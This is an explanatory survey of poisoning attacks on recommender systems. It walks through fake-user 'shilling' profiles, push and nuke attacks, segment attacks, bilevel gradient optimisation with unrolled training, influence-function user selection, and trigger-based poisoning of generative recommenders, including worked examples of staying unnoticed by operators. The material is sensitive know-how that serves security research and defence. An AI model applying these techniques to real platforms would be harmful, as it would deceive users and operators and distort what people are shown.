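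Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this on the best available defence for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. They changed only background pixels, by any amount, so that each digit remained clearly readable. The defended classifier got every altered digit wrong. They also drew a line across each digit at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the model, and typically needed only six attempts to cause an error.

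## Why does an attacker of a recommender invent users instead of altering an input?

The closest equivalent of a classifier's input in a recommender is a user's own history of ratings or clicks, which an outsider cannot edit without breaking into the account. Tang and colleagues therefore treat test-time attacks on recommenders as a problem for ordinary computer security, and argue that creating fake users is more practical.

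Breaking into accounts would also be inefficient, because a stolen account gives the attacker control over only one person's input, while a fake user's ratings can affect everyone the system considers similar. Attackers can freely edit the history of their own accounts, but when the system uses that history as input, it changes only the recommendations they see themselves. It affects other people only when the system trains on it.

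Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005), in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, point out that in most information systems, a stranger who can change how the system behaves has already broken its security. But a recommender is supposed to change its behaviour when strangers add ratings, so its operator has to judge whether the ratings are honest.

### Push and nuke attacks

An attacker of a classifier usually wants it to misjudge a particular input, while an attacker of a recommender usually wants to move a particular item up or down in many people's lists. Researchers call raising an item a push attack and lowering one a nuke attack. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) mentions a third aim, making all of a system's recommendations worse so that its users leave for a competitor.

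The usual motive is money. Tang and colleagues cite a report that one extra star in a product's rating can raise the seller's revenue by 5 to 9 percent. Lam and Riedl note that in 2001 Sony Pictures admitted promoting its films with quotes from made-up critics.

A seller may also care about what else is in the list. Burke and colleagues therefore measure an attack by the attacker's expected utility,

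E = Σₖ wₖ P(k),

where P(k) is the probability of outcome k and wₖ is its value to the attacker. The payoff is the increase in E. Suppose a publisher values an appearance of its own book in a user's list at 1 and an appearance of a rival's book at −0.5. An attack raises the share of lists containing its own book from 2% to 8%, but also raises the rival's share from 10% to 14%. E rises from −0.03 to 0.01, so the payoff is 0.04 per user. Counting only the publisher's own book would give 0.06.

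### How two fake neighbours change a prediction

The user-user method predicts a rating from the ratings of similar users, as in the example of Ana and her films. Lam and Riedl use the formula

predicted rating of item i for user u = r̄ᵤ + Σᵥ wᵤᵥ (rᵥᵢ − r̄ᵥ) / Σᵥ |wᵤᵥ|.

Here r̄ᵤ is user u's average rating, the sums run over the user's neighbours v, and wᵤᵥ is the similarity between u and v. The term rᵥᵢ − r̄ᵥ is how far neighbour v rated the item above or below their own average.

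Suppose a user has an average rating of 3 and three neighbours with a similarity of 0.5. All three gave the target item exactly their own average rating, so the prediction is 3. An attacker then adds two fake users with a similarity of 0.8, who each rate the target 1.4 above their own average. The prediction becomes

3 + (2 × 0.8 × 1.4) / (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.8) = 3 + 2.24 / 3.1 ≈ 3.72.

No real record has changed, including the user's own. A figure of 1.4 is realistic because a fake user with an average rating of 3.6 contributes that much by giving the target five stars. The same fake user could instead give the target one star, which is 2.6 below that average and would lower the prediction to 1.66.

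The attacker cannot change the real user's average rating, r̄ᵤ, but chooses every rating that a fake user gives. These ratings include rᵥᵢ, the rating of the target item, and determine the fake user's average, r̄ᵥ. They also help determine the similarity wᵤᵥ, which the system computes by comparing them with the real user's ratings. This is why fake users rate other items as well as the target.

The first few fake neighbours have the most effect:

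| Fake neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.72 | 4.02 | 4.28 |

However many fake users the attacker adds, the prediction stays below 4.4, which is the user's average plus 1.4. It reaches 4.4 only if the real neighbours are excluded. That can happen because a recommender usually uses only a fixed number of the most similar users who have rated the item. If the limit in this example were two, the fake users would displace all three real ones. The prediction would also be 4.4 for a new item that no real user had rated.

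A neighbour method computes predictions directly from stored ratings, without first fitting weights. Researchers still class fake users as a training-time attack, because the fake users alter the data behind the predictions rather than the history of the person who receives them.

### The first studies

Neil Hurley, in a tutorial on the *Robustness of Recommender Systems*, dates the idea of designing fake profiles to manipulate a recommender to 2002. In one early scenario, an author invents readers to promote a book. Lam and Riedl based their attacks on a closely related idea from a 2000 paper by Chrysanthos Dellarocas about online reputation systems. In that paper, invented users imitate real ones and give the target a very high rating.

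In *Promoting Recommendations* (2002), O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre objected that researchers had compared the accuracy of many recommendation methods but not their robustness, the ability to keep making good predictions from noisy data. They argued that robustness tests should consider deliberate attacks by malicious users. O'Mahony's group then showed that fake users could raise or lower the predictions of a user-user recommender. Burke and colleagues credit the group with distinguishing push attacks, which aim to raise predictions, from nuke attacks, which aim to lower them.

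In some of these experiments, the attacker copied the complete records of real users and added a high rating for the target. These experiments show that the method is vulnerable, but few real attackers could see so much data. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre later found in *Recommender Systems* (2005) that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the ratings.

Research on fake-user attacks began alongside the work on spam filters. Dalvi and colleagues published their minimum cost camouflage in 2004, the same year that Lam and Riedl compared the contest over detecting fake users to the arms race over spam. Both lines of work are about a decade older than the first adversarial examples for deep networks. Biggio and Roli date the start of adversarial machine learning to 2004, two years after the fake-user papers of 2002.

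### Lam and Riedl's experiment

Lam and Riedl belonged to GroupLens, the research group that ran the film recommender MovieLens. They took 999,799 real MovieLens ratings, which 7,463 users had given to 3,404 films on a scale of 1 to 5, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users. Each fake user gave 22 target films the highest rating in a push attack, or the lowest in a nuke attack. The targets ranged from a film that nobody had rated to one with 2,654 ratings.

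The fake users also rated every other film. In the random attack, their ratings came from a normal distribution with the overall mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1. The average attack used the same standard deviation but centred each film's ratings on that film's own average. An attacker could often look up these averages, because MovieLens and other film sites published them.

Lam and Riedl tried each attack on the user-user method above, with 20 neighbours, and on an item-item method. The item-item method predicts a user's rating of a film from their own ratings of the 20 most similar films.

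Earlier researchers had measured how much predictions changed. A prediction can change without putting the film on anyone's list, so Lam and Riedl also counted how many of the 22 target films appeared, on average, in each user's top 40. They chose 40 because half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films. The table gives the results for 100 fake users.

| Method | Attack | Average change in the targets' predicted ratings | Change in the targets' top-40 appearances | Rise in overall error |
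|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-user | Push, random | +0.83 | +1,649% | 0.009 |
| User-user | Push, average | +1.30 | +1,918% | 0.019 |
| User-user | Nuke, random | −0.76 | −32% | 0.010 |
| User-user | Nuke, average | −0.96 | −75% | 0.023 |
| Item-item | Push, random | +0.07 | +229% | 0.004 |
| Item-item | Push, average | +0.47 | +117% | 0.010 |
| Item-item | Nuke, random | +0.09 | +333% | 0.004 |
| Item-item | Nuke, average | −0.36 | −71% | 0.014 |

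Before the attack, the user-user method put an average of 0.57 targets in each top 40. Adding 100 fake users raised this by 1,918%, to about 11.5, more than a quarter of the list. Even 25 fake users raised it to about 7.9. With the item-item method, the same attack by 100 fake users only raised the average from 0.24 to about 0.52. Lam and Riedl therefore advised operators to prefer item-item methods.

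The item-item results also support their choice of measure. The average push attack raised predictions by almost half a star and the random attack by only 0.07, yet the random attack put more targets on people's lists.

The random nuke attack on the item-item method made its targets more popular, and Lam and Riedl were unsure why. They also found that push attacks moved predictions further than nuke attacks did. The user-user formula suggests the reverse, since one star is further than five stars from the average of 3.6. Lam and Riedl suggest that push attacks may be easier because the average is above the middle of the scale. That would help predictions reach the maximum, but it does not explain why push attacks moved them further.

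#### Would the operator notice?

The last column of the table shows the rise in mean absolute error, which is the average difference between predicted and actual ratings. No attack raised it by more than 0.023 stars. An average over thousands of films barely reflects the errors on 22 of them, so an operator could easily miss an attack that had filled people's lists with the targets. But researchers sometimes treat equally small differences between two methods as significant, so an operator who watched the error closely might notice some attacks. Lam and Riedl concluded that their evidence did not settle whether operators would notice.

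Lam and Riedl acknowledge that an operator could also detect these attacks simply by looking for users with too many ratings. Each fake user rated all 3,404 films, while the average real user had rated 134. The 100 fake users equalled only 1.3% of the number of real users, but they added about 340,000 ratings, a third as many as the real users had given. Lam and Riedl made the fake users rate everything because both recommenders reduce a similarity score when it relies on few shared ratings. The experiment therefore shows what fake users can do when nobody removes them, but not how few ratings an attack needs.

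#### Which items were easiest to promote?

On the user-user method, films with few ratings gained the most top-40 appearances, probably because the formula had few real neighbours to balance the fake ones. New products, which are especially worth promoting, are therefore also easy to promote. Lam and Riedl suggested that operators collect the first ratings for a new item from professional critics or trusted volunteers.

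One long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were already doing this for new films, which partly prompted the study. Lam and Riedl looked hard for signs of it in their own system and found none.

A reviewer suggested that the user-user method had done badly only because it used 20 neighbours, so a few fake users could displace the real ones. Lam and Riedl repeated some experiments with 500 neighbours. The results hardly changed, and the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to manipulate overall.

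### What fake users rate besides the target

The other items that a fake user rates are called filler items. By 2005, researchers had described several ways of choosing and rating them. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, compared these by the effort of learning about the system and its users (knowledge cost) and the effort of entering the fake profiles and ratings (execution cost). The table describes the push version of each attack, in which fake users give the target the highest rating.

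| Attack | Ratings for other items | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | copied from real users | real users' complete records |
| Random | scattered around the overall average | the overall average |
| Average | scattered around each item's own average | the average for every item used |
| Bandwagon | highest for a few very popular items, random for the rest | which items are popular |
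| Favourite item | highest for items that one user likes, usually lowest for the rest | that user's tastes |
| Segment | highest for items that a group of users likes, usually lowest for the rest | what that group likes |

In a bandwagon attack, fake users also rate the few bestsellers that receive a large share of all ratings. Mobasher and colleagues give the example of an author whose fake readers also praise *The Da Vinci Code*. So many real readers have rated that book that the fake ones have something in common with almost everyone. The attacker needs no data from the recommender, because bestseller lists are public. Against the user-user method, this attack was about as effective as the average attack.

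The average attack also needs less information than Lam and Riedl gave it. According to Mobasher and colleagues, it can work just as well on the user-user method when the fake users rate only a small subset of items. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues (2006) report in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* that the random attack, by contrast, usually needs a rating for every item to be effective.

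### Attacking the item-item method

The item-item method is harder to manipulate because its predictions come from the user's own ratings:

predicted rating of item i for user u = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ rᵤⱼ / Σⱼ sᵢⱼ,

where the sums run over the items j most similar to i that the user has rated, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the two items. The method ignores negative similarities, so this is a weighted average of ratings that the user really gave. It can never exceed the highest of them, and it reaches 5 only if the user gave five stars to every item in the sum. This is probably why almost no predictions reached 5 in Lam and Riedl's push attacks on the item-item method. With 100 fake users and the average attack, 48% of the predictions for targets reached 5 under the user-user method, compared with 0.1% under the item-item method.

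An attacker can still change the similarities. Suppose a user gave film A five stars, film B three and film C two. The target's similarity is 0.2 to A and 0.6 to both B and C, so the prediction is (1 + 1.8 + 1.2) / 1.4 ≈ 2.9. If fake users raise the similarity to A to 0.8 and lower the other two to 0.1, the prediction becomes (4 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 1 = 4.5, even though the user's three ratings haven't changed.

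To see which fake ratings would do this, it helps to look at how the method measures similarity. Mobasher and colleagues use the adjusted cosine,

sᵢⱼ = Σᵤ (rᵤᵢ − r̄ᵤ)(rᵤⱼ − r̄ᵤ) / (√Σᵤ (rᵤᵢ − r̄ᵤ)² × √Σᵤ (rᵤⱼ − r̄ᵤ)²).

Each user adds one product to the sum in the numerator. The product is positive if the user rated both items above or both below their own average, and negative if they rated one above and the other below.

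In a random push attack, a fake user rates the target well above average but is as likely to rate any other film above average as below. The products of the target's and the other film's deviations from average therefore mostly cancel across fake users, which fits the small shift of 0.07 that Lam and Riedl measured. In an average attack, the products are mostly positive for well-liked films and negative for disliked ones, so the target comes to resemble films that most people enjoy, but not any particular user's favourites.

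The segment attack chooses fake ratings so that the products raise the target's predicted ratings as much as possible for a chosen group of users. Suppose a fake user gives five stars to the target and three horror films, and one star to four other films. The fake user's average is 3, so this profile adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the sum for the target and each horror film, and 2 × (−2) = −4 to the sum for the target and each of the other four. The target becomes more similar to the horror films and less similar to the other four. Horror fans rated those horror films highly, so the recommender predicts that they will rate the target higher too.

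Burke and colleagues first imagined a segment attack that would promote one book and demote its competitors in the same genre. They saw that simply combining the two in one profile would fail, because a fake user who gave low ratings to the genre's favourites would no longer resemble its fans, the people the attacker wanted to reach. The version that Mobasher and colleagues tested instead gives the favourites top ratings, so the attacker has to praise competing products.

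Mobasher and colleagues tested this attack on a smaller MovieLens collection, with 100,000 ratings by 943 users on 1,682 films. They defined horror fans as users who had given a 4 or 5 to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. Among these users, the attack on the item-item method worked better than the average attack, although it required much less knowledge. They found the same with fans of Harrison Ford's films. The effect was weaker when they counted anyone who liked just one of the five horror films as a fan.

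Williams and colleagues, a largely overlapping group, used the same collection and reported that about ten fake users raised predicted ratings for horror fans by 0.6 stars under the item-item method. The average effect on all users was unremarkable, so an operator who looked only at that average could miss the attack even though it had reached the most likely customers. The segment attack had an even larger effect on horror fans under the user-user method.

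Lam and Riedl's advice to prefer item-item methods therefore holds for the attacks they tried, but an attacker who knows what a group of users likes can get around much of the protection. Neighbour methods may also be unusually easy to attack. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* presents theory and experiments in which common neighbour methods can be highly vulnerable, while some methods whose predictions depend linearly or nearly linearly on the data are relatively robust. Williams and colleagues found that grouping users by shared interests and predicting from each group's combined profile resisted the segment attack better than either neighbour method.

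All of these attacks follow rules that researchers designed by hand. Tang and colleagues list three weaknesses of such rules: they produce fake users who resemble one another and so are easier to detect, they are hard to adapt to a different goal, and they do not directly optimise what the attacker wants. More recent attacks therefore compute the fake ratings or clicks that best achieve the attacker's goal.

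## How does the optimisation problem change when the attacker adds users to the training data?

Computing the best clicks for fake users is harder than computing a perturbation, because a fake click has no effect until the recommender trains on it. The attacker therefore has to predict how training on the fake clicks will change the recommender.

### The two problems side by side

| | Attack on a finished classifier | Attack with fake users |
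|---|---|---|
| What the attacker chooses | a perturbation δ of one input | a table of fake clicks, with one row per fake user |
| What stays fixed | the trained weights | the real users' records and the training procedure, but not the weights |
| Objective | the smallest δ that changes the answer, or the highest loss within a budget | the lowest attack loss on the predictions for real users |
| Constraint | valid pixel values and, for a fixed budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | every entry is 0 or 1, with a limit on fake users and often on clicks per user |
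| Cost of testing one candidate | one run of the model | training a model again |
| Who is affected | whoever relies on the answer to that input | potentially every user of the recommender |

The biggest practical difference is the amount of computation needed to test each attempt. An attack on an image classifier can make thousands of attempts because each one takes a single run of a trained network. An attacker who adds fake users has to train a surrogate model on the real and fake data together to see what one set of clicks would do.

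Adversarial training also puts one optimisation problem inside another, but in the opposite order. The defender chooses weights knowing that an attacker will then choose perturbations, whereas a fake-user attacker chooses data knowing that the operator will then fit weights to it.

### Deriving the bilevel problem

A fixed-budget attack on a classifier leaves the weights θ unchanged and chooses δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y). An attacker who adds fake users cannot change x, the real user's record, so they can change that user's recommendations only by changing θ.

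Let X be the table of real clicks and X̂ the table of fake ones. The operator cannot tell the two apart, so training finds

θ* = the θ that minimises L_train(X, θ) + L_train(X̂, θ).

The attacker cares only about the scores that the trained recommender predicts for real users, written R(θ*), and so solves

minimise L_attack(R(θ*)) over all allowed tables X̂.

Tang and colleagues use this form, which is a bilevel optimisation problem because the attacker's outer problem contains the operator's inner one. They write that they had not seen this formulation discussed explicitly in earlier work on fake users. But Li, Wang and colleagues had already posed the same nested problem, without calling it bilevel, in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016).

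To promote an item k to every real user, Tang and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss with k as the "right" answer for everyone:

L_attack = −Σᵤ ln( exp(rᵤₖ) / Σᵢ exp(rᵤᵢ) ),

where rᵤᵢ is the predicted score of item i for user u. Suppose a user's scores for three items are 2, 1 and 0, and the target is the one with 1. The fraction is 0.24 and the loss is 1.41. If fake users raise the target's score to 2.5, the fraction becomes 0.59 and the loss falls to 0.52.

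### Choosing a loss for the attacker

The attacker wants a high hit ratio, but a gradient search cannot use the hit ratio directly. It changes only when the target item enters or leaves a user's recommendation list, so its gradient is zero everywhere else. Researchers have replaced it with several smoother losses, which direct the attack at different users.

Li and colleagues let the attacker maximise a weighted sum of the predicted ratings for chosen items, maximise the total change in all predictions to make the system useless, or combine the two goals. Giving the total change a negative weight produces an attack that promotes one item while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. However, a sum of ratings can rise without putting the target item on any user's recommendation list.

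Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, instead compare the target with the items already in each user's list. For each of those items, they add

g(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x/b)),

where x is the item's lead over the target and b is 0.01. This is close to 1 while the item is ahead and close to 0 once the target has overtaken it, so the sum roughly counts the items still to beat. The slope of g is about 20 when the lead is 0.01 but only 0.005 when it is 0.1. The search therefore concentrates on users for whom the target has nearly made the list.

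By contrast, the cross-entropy loss gives more weight to users whose fraction in the formula is small. Its slope with respect to the target's score is one minus that fraction, so it is 0.999 for a user whose fraction is 0.001 and 0.7 for one whose fraction is 0.3. Li, Di and Chen, in *Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems*, criticise earlier attacks for concentrating in this way on users who have little inclination toward the target and are therefore hard to influence.

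A loss that only promotes the target can also push the items a user likes down the list. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* that the resulting fall in accuracy could alert the operator, so their loss rewards high scores for both the target and each user's preferred items.

### Why the attacker cannot try every table

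With one fake user and three items there are 2³ = 8 possible rows of clicks, and with two fake users there are 64 possible tables. In general, the number of tables is

2^(number of fake users × number of items).

Tang and colleagues tested their method on a small artificial data set with 100 fake users and 300 items. To try every possible table of fake interactions, the attacker would have to train 2^30,000 models, one for each table.

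Limiting how many clicks each fake user can make still leaves a very large search. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* estimates its size, with a limit of N clicks per fake user, as roughly the number of items raised to the power (N × the number of fake users). For one of its data sets, taken from MovieLens and containing 3,232 films, 60 fake users with 38 clicks each give a figure of about 10^8,000, compared with 10^58,000 possible tables of clicks without the limit.

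Fang, Gong and Liu show that the version with star ratings is an integer programming problem, and integer programming is NP-hard in general. Researchers therefore look for a good solution instead of the best one, as attackers of neural networks do.

### Turning fractions back into clicks

Gradient descent changes values in small steps, but a click is either present or absent. Researchers therefore let each entry of X̂ take fractional values during the search and convert them to 0 or 1 afterwards. Rounding is a smaller problem in image attacks. Pixels have 256 brightness levels, so rounding to the nearest one moves a value by at most 1/510 of the range, much less than rounding can move a click.

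Tang and colleagues set every entry of at least 0.2 to 1 and the rest to 0. They call 0.2 a practical choice that an attacker could tune by trying several values. In their algorithm as written, this conversion follows every update, so a 0 becomes a 1 only if a single update adds at least 0.2, and a 1 becomes a 0 only if a single update subtracts more than 0.8. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* instead keeps the N highest entries for each fake user, which also enforces the click limit.

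With star ratings, the attacker must choose which items to rate and what ratings to give. Li and colleagues choose the items at random and optimise only the ratings, clipping any that fall outside the scale. Fang, Gong and Liu instead optimise the choice of items. They compute a fractional rating for every item, with an ℓ1 penalty that keeps most of the ratings small, and use the items with the highest values as filler items. They then discard these values and set the final ratings with Lam and Riedl's average attack, so that the fake users look more ordinary.

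### How a fake click reaches a real user's score

To update the fake clicks, the attacker needs the gradient of the attack loss with respect to X̂. By the chain rule, it has two parts:

dL_attack/dX̂ = ∂L_attack/∂X̂ + (∂L_attack/∂θ*) × (∂θ*/∂X̂).

The first part is the direct effect of a click on the attack loss when the weights are held fixed. The second is the effect through training, which equals the click's effect on the trained weights multiplied by the effect of those weights on the attack loss.

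In matrix factorisation trained by gradient descent, the direct part is zero. A real user's predicted score is the product of that user's vector and the item's vector, so fake clicks affect the score only by changing these vectors during training.

A recommender with one item, one real user and one fake user shows how this works. Each vector has a single entry: 1 for the real user, 0.5 for the fake user and 0.2 for the item. The real user's predicted score is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. Write x̂ for the fake user's entry in the table, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The squared error on that entry is (x̂ − 0.5q)², where q is the item's factor. With the user factors fixed, one training step of size 0.1 on this error gives

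new q = 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 × (x̂ − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.19 + 0.1x̂.

The item's factor q is 0.19 without the fake click and 0.29 with it. The real user's score is 1 × q, so the fake click raises it from 0.19 to 0.29 as well. An attacker who calculated only the direct part of the gradient would get zero and conclude that the click was useless.

These figures include only the fake user's error. If the real user has not clicked the item and training also fits that 0, the item's factor falls by another 0.04 in either case, to 0.15 or 0.25, so the fake user's click still adds 0.1.

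### Unrolling the training

Real training takes many steps, and each one passes on some of the effect of earlier ones. With both users' records included, every step in the example replaces q with

0.75q + 0.1x̂.

The click adds 0.1 at each step, and three quarters of its earlier effect carries over. Its total effect on the trained factor is 0.1 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …), which approaches 0.4.

Unrolling calculates how the fake clicks affect the attack loss by treating the whole training run as one long formula. The attacker trains the surrogate, saving its weights at every step, then works backwards from the attack loss through each step to the fake clicks. Software that computes gradients automatically can do this for most recommenders trained by gradient descent.

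Unrolling the training takes a lot of memory and time. If the surrogate has m weights and trains for L steps, the attacker has to store L × m numbers, while ordinary training keeps only the latest m. A model with a billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes at the usual precision, so unrolling 100 steps would need about 400 gigabytes. The backward pass also takes time proportional to L × m, and the attacker has to repeat the entire calculation each time the fake clicks change.

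Tang and colleagues therefore also tried a cheaper version, which trains for all L steps but works backwards through only the last few. In the example, this gives the following estimates of the click's effect:

| Steps unrolled | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect on the item's factor | 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.305 | 0.377 | 0.400 |

Five steps recover 76% of the effect here. If training ignored the real user's 0, each step would carry over 95% of the earlier effect instead of 75%, and the last five of 100 steps would recover only 23%. A short unrolling is therefore less accurate when the effects of early steps last longer. With a single click, the estimate is too small but has the right sign. With thousands of clicks, it can underestimate the effects of some clicks more than others, so the attacker may choose the wrong ones.

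#### Tang and colleagues' synthetic test

To measure how much a short unrolling loses, Tang and colleagues built an artificial data set with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items. They gave each real user and each item a random vector of 20 numbers and recorded a click wherever the dot product of their vectors exceeded 5, which left 88% of the user-item table empty. The surrogate was weighted regularised matrix factorisation (WRMF) with vectors of 16 numbers. They updated the fake clicks 50 times and trained the surrogate for 100 steps each time.

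Unrolling all 100 steps gave the target an HR@10 of 0.568, compared with 0.368 for unrolling only 5% of them. The full attack hardly changed how well the recommender predicted real users' clicks, so an operator who checked only overall accuracy would probably not have noticed it.

The conditions favoured the attacker. There was one fake user for every nine real ones, and the surrogate and the victim were the same model, so the attack did not have to transfer. Tang and colleagues warn that the 65% is not guaranteed for other data or models. On real data from a location-sharing service, they used fake users equal to 1% of the real ones and unrolled 10% of the training steps.

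### Skipping the training steps

Li and colleagues had found a way to avoid unrolling four years earlier. It uses the fact that the slope of the training loss is zero once training has finished. In the example, this means that

1 × (0 − 1 × q) + 0.5 × (x̂ − 0.5 × q) = 0,

and so q = 0.5x̂ / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.4x̂. The effect of the click is 0.4, the same as the result of unrolling 100 steps, but the attacker has not had to save any of them.

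With longer vectors and a penalty λ on their size, the effect of fake user v's rating on the vector of item i is

(λI + Σᵤ pᵤpᵤᵀ)⁻¹ pᵥ,

where pᵤ is the vector of user u, I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over all real and fake users who rated the item. This formula suits a training method called alternating least squares, which solves for all the item vectors while the user vectors stay fixed, then for all the user vectors while the item vectors stay fixed, and repeats. The attacker still has to train the surrogate to the end before each update, because the formula assumes that the slope has reached zero.

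It is also only an approximation, because Li and colleagues treat the real users' vectors as constant. Under full retraining, a fake rating that changes an item's vector also changes the vectors of the real users who rated that item, and these in turn change other items' vectors.

Tang and colleagues overstate their criticism when they write that Li and colleagues and other earlier researchers completely ignored the part of the gradient that passes through training. Li and colleagues' formula measures how a trained item vector responds to a fake rating, which is an effect of training. Tang and colleagues count it as part of the direct effect because alternating least squares gives a formula for the predictions that contains the ratings themselves. They are right that Li and colleagues' formula is incomplete, because it omits the knock-on effect on other vectors.

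#### Recommenders in which the direct part is not zero

Some recommenders use the click data as a direct input to their predictions. Tang and colleagues built a surrogate like this, a neural network called an item autoencoder. For each item, the network takes in all real and fake users' clicks on it and outputs a score for every user. A fake click is therefore part of the input, like a pixel in an image, and the attacker can compute a direct gradient for it with almost no extra time or memory.

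The attack was weaker when it used only the direct part of the gradient, which ignores training, than when it also unrolled many training steps. But unrolling all 100 steps did not give the best result. Tang and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong gradient can help the search escape poor local minima, as random noise often does in neural network training.

In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018) attacked a recommender with no trained weights. The recommender treats users and items as points in a network, with a link for every rating. For each user, it simulates a random walk that starts at that user, follows links with probabilities proportional to the ratings, and sometimes jumps back to the start. It then recommends the unrated items the walk visits most often.

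Suppose a real user has rated only film A, and a fake user gives the same rating to film A and to the target. If nobody else has rated film A, a walk from the real user always goes to film A first. From there it has a one in two chance of moving to the fake user, and from the fake user a one in two chance of moving to the target. The target was unreachable before the fake user was added. Ignoring the jumps back, the walk now has a one in four chance of reaching it within three steps.

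The attacker does not need to train a model to compute how a fake rating changes these probabilities, but the ratings still have to be whole numbers. Fang and colleagues again optimised fractional ratings and then converted them to whole numbers. They report that adding fake users equal in number to 1% of the real ones raised an unpopular item's hit ratio by a factor of about 580 in one setting. Since a hit ratio cannot exceed 100%, it must have been below 0.2% before the attack.

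#### What influence functions add

Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) returned to matrix factorisation. They added fake users one at a time, computing the gradient for each with the same zero-slope condition as Li and colleagues. They used the influence functions in the paper's title separately, to select which real users the attack should concentrate on.

An influence function estimates how a trained model's prediction would change if one training record were missing, without retraining the model. The estimate combines the gradient of that record's loss with the curvature of the total loss, which determines how far the weights would move. Fang and colleagues estimate this for every rating and sum the results for each user. The attack loss then covers only the 400 users with the highest totals, whose ratings have the most effect on predictions for the target item, instead of all users.

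They describe finding the best group of users as NP-hard and prove that choosing users greedily achieves at least 63% of the best possible total influence. But they define a group's influence as the sum of its members' influences, so choosing the 400 users with the highest influence is exactly optimal, and the problem is easier than they suggest.

The table gives HR@10 for target items when the attacker knew the whole system and added fake users equal in number to 0.5% of the real ones. One data set contains Amazon music ratings, and the other contains ratings from the review site Yelp.

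| Attack | Amazon music | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Li and colleagues' gradient attack | 9.5% | 16.2% |
| Fang and colleagues, loss over all users | 13.6% | 23.0% |
| Fang and colleagues, 400 random users | 9.4% | 16.5% |
| Fang and colleagues, 400 influential users | 15.2% | 22.6% |

Selecting influential users worked much better than selecting random ones, but only about as well as using every user. On Yelp it did slightly worse than using every user at this attack size and slightly better at the other four sizes tested. Most of the improvement over Li and colleagues must therefore come from other changes, such as a loss based on top-ten lists and filler items chosen by optimisation instead of at random. Influence functions may help here mainly by letting the attacker optimise over 400 users instead of thousands.

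### What has replaced these approximations since 2025?

Gradient attacks still use much the same approximations. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, from April 2026, trains a surrogate, computes a gradient, updates the fake clicks and repeats. Its new step comes between the training and the update. It shifts the surrogate's weights a short distance in the direction that most weakens the attack, then computes the gradient there. The problem now has three levels:

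- train the surrogate on the real and fake data;
- find the nearby weights on which the attack works worst;
- choose fake clicks that still work with those weights.

The extra step is meant to make the attack transfer better to other recommenders. It adds only one backward pass per update, which is little computation compared with retraining the surrogate.

The paper also tests Tang and colleagues' method on MovieLens data, with fake users equal to 1% of the real ones. When the victim was the same type of model as the surrogate, the method raised the share of real users who saw at least one of five target films in their top 20 from 6.1% to 7.4%, and the extra step raised it to 7.8%. These gains are much smaller than those of Fang, Gong and Liu, whose attack reached 44% on Yelp with the same proportion of fake users.

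Part of the reason is probably that the two recommenders treat missing entries differently, though the data sets and measures also differ. The Yelp recommender learns only from ratings that exist, so a few fake users can largely determine the vector of an item that hardly anyone has rated. The MovieLens recommender also fits a 0 for every real user who has not clicked the film. In the example with a single item, including the real user's 0 reduces the final effect of a fake click from 2 to 0.4.

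Truncated training is also still used outside recommender systems. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) studies models that predict a number, and estimates the attacker's gradient after a reduced number of training steps. Tang and colleagues instead finish the training and then work backwards through only part of it.

#### Training a generator

Some newer attacks train a model to generate fake users, adjusting the model's weights instead of individual entries in the table of clicks. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) does this for recommenders that also use information about each person. Ideally, the attacker would retrain the surrogate after every batch of fake users and unroll one step. The paper reports that leaving the surrogate unchanged between batches gives comparable results with much less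 computation, even though the gradient is no longer exact.

Zhao and colleagues attack sequential recommenders, which predict a person's next click from the order of earlier ones. A fake user is therefore a sequence of items instead of a row of 0s and 1s. They keep the bilevel problem and the surrogate, but build each sequence one item at a time, choosing items that are relevant and different from those already in it. Without the requirement that items differ, a surrogate trained to promote the target tends to add it repeatedly.

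*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* adds a second inner problem. One inner model stands in for the recommender and the other for a detector of fake users. The attacker optimises a weighted sum of promoting the target and escaping detection. The attack also generates reviews for the fake users.

#### Attacks without gradients

Other recent attacks avoid differentiating through training. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) attacks generative recommenders, which represent each item as a short code and generate the next item's code piece by piece, as a language model generates text. The attacker wants the target item to be recommended after people click a particular popular item, called the trigger. Every fake history therefore ends with the trigger followed by the target, and the attacker chooses only the items before them.

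To solve the problem exactly, the attacker would need to know how each possible beginning of a fake history changes the retrained model. Zhang and colleagues instead give each beginning a score U, based on how often its items appear in the recommender's recommendations and how highly the recommender ranks the trigger after them. The attacker can learn both by querying the recommender before the attack. They divide the fake histories among the beginnings in proportion to exp(U/α), where a smaller α concentrates them on the highest-scoring beginnings. For three beginnings with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, setting α = 0.3 gives shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

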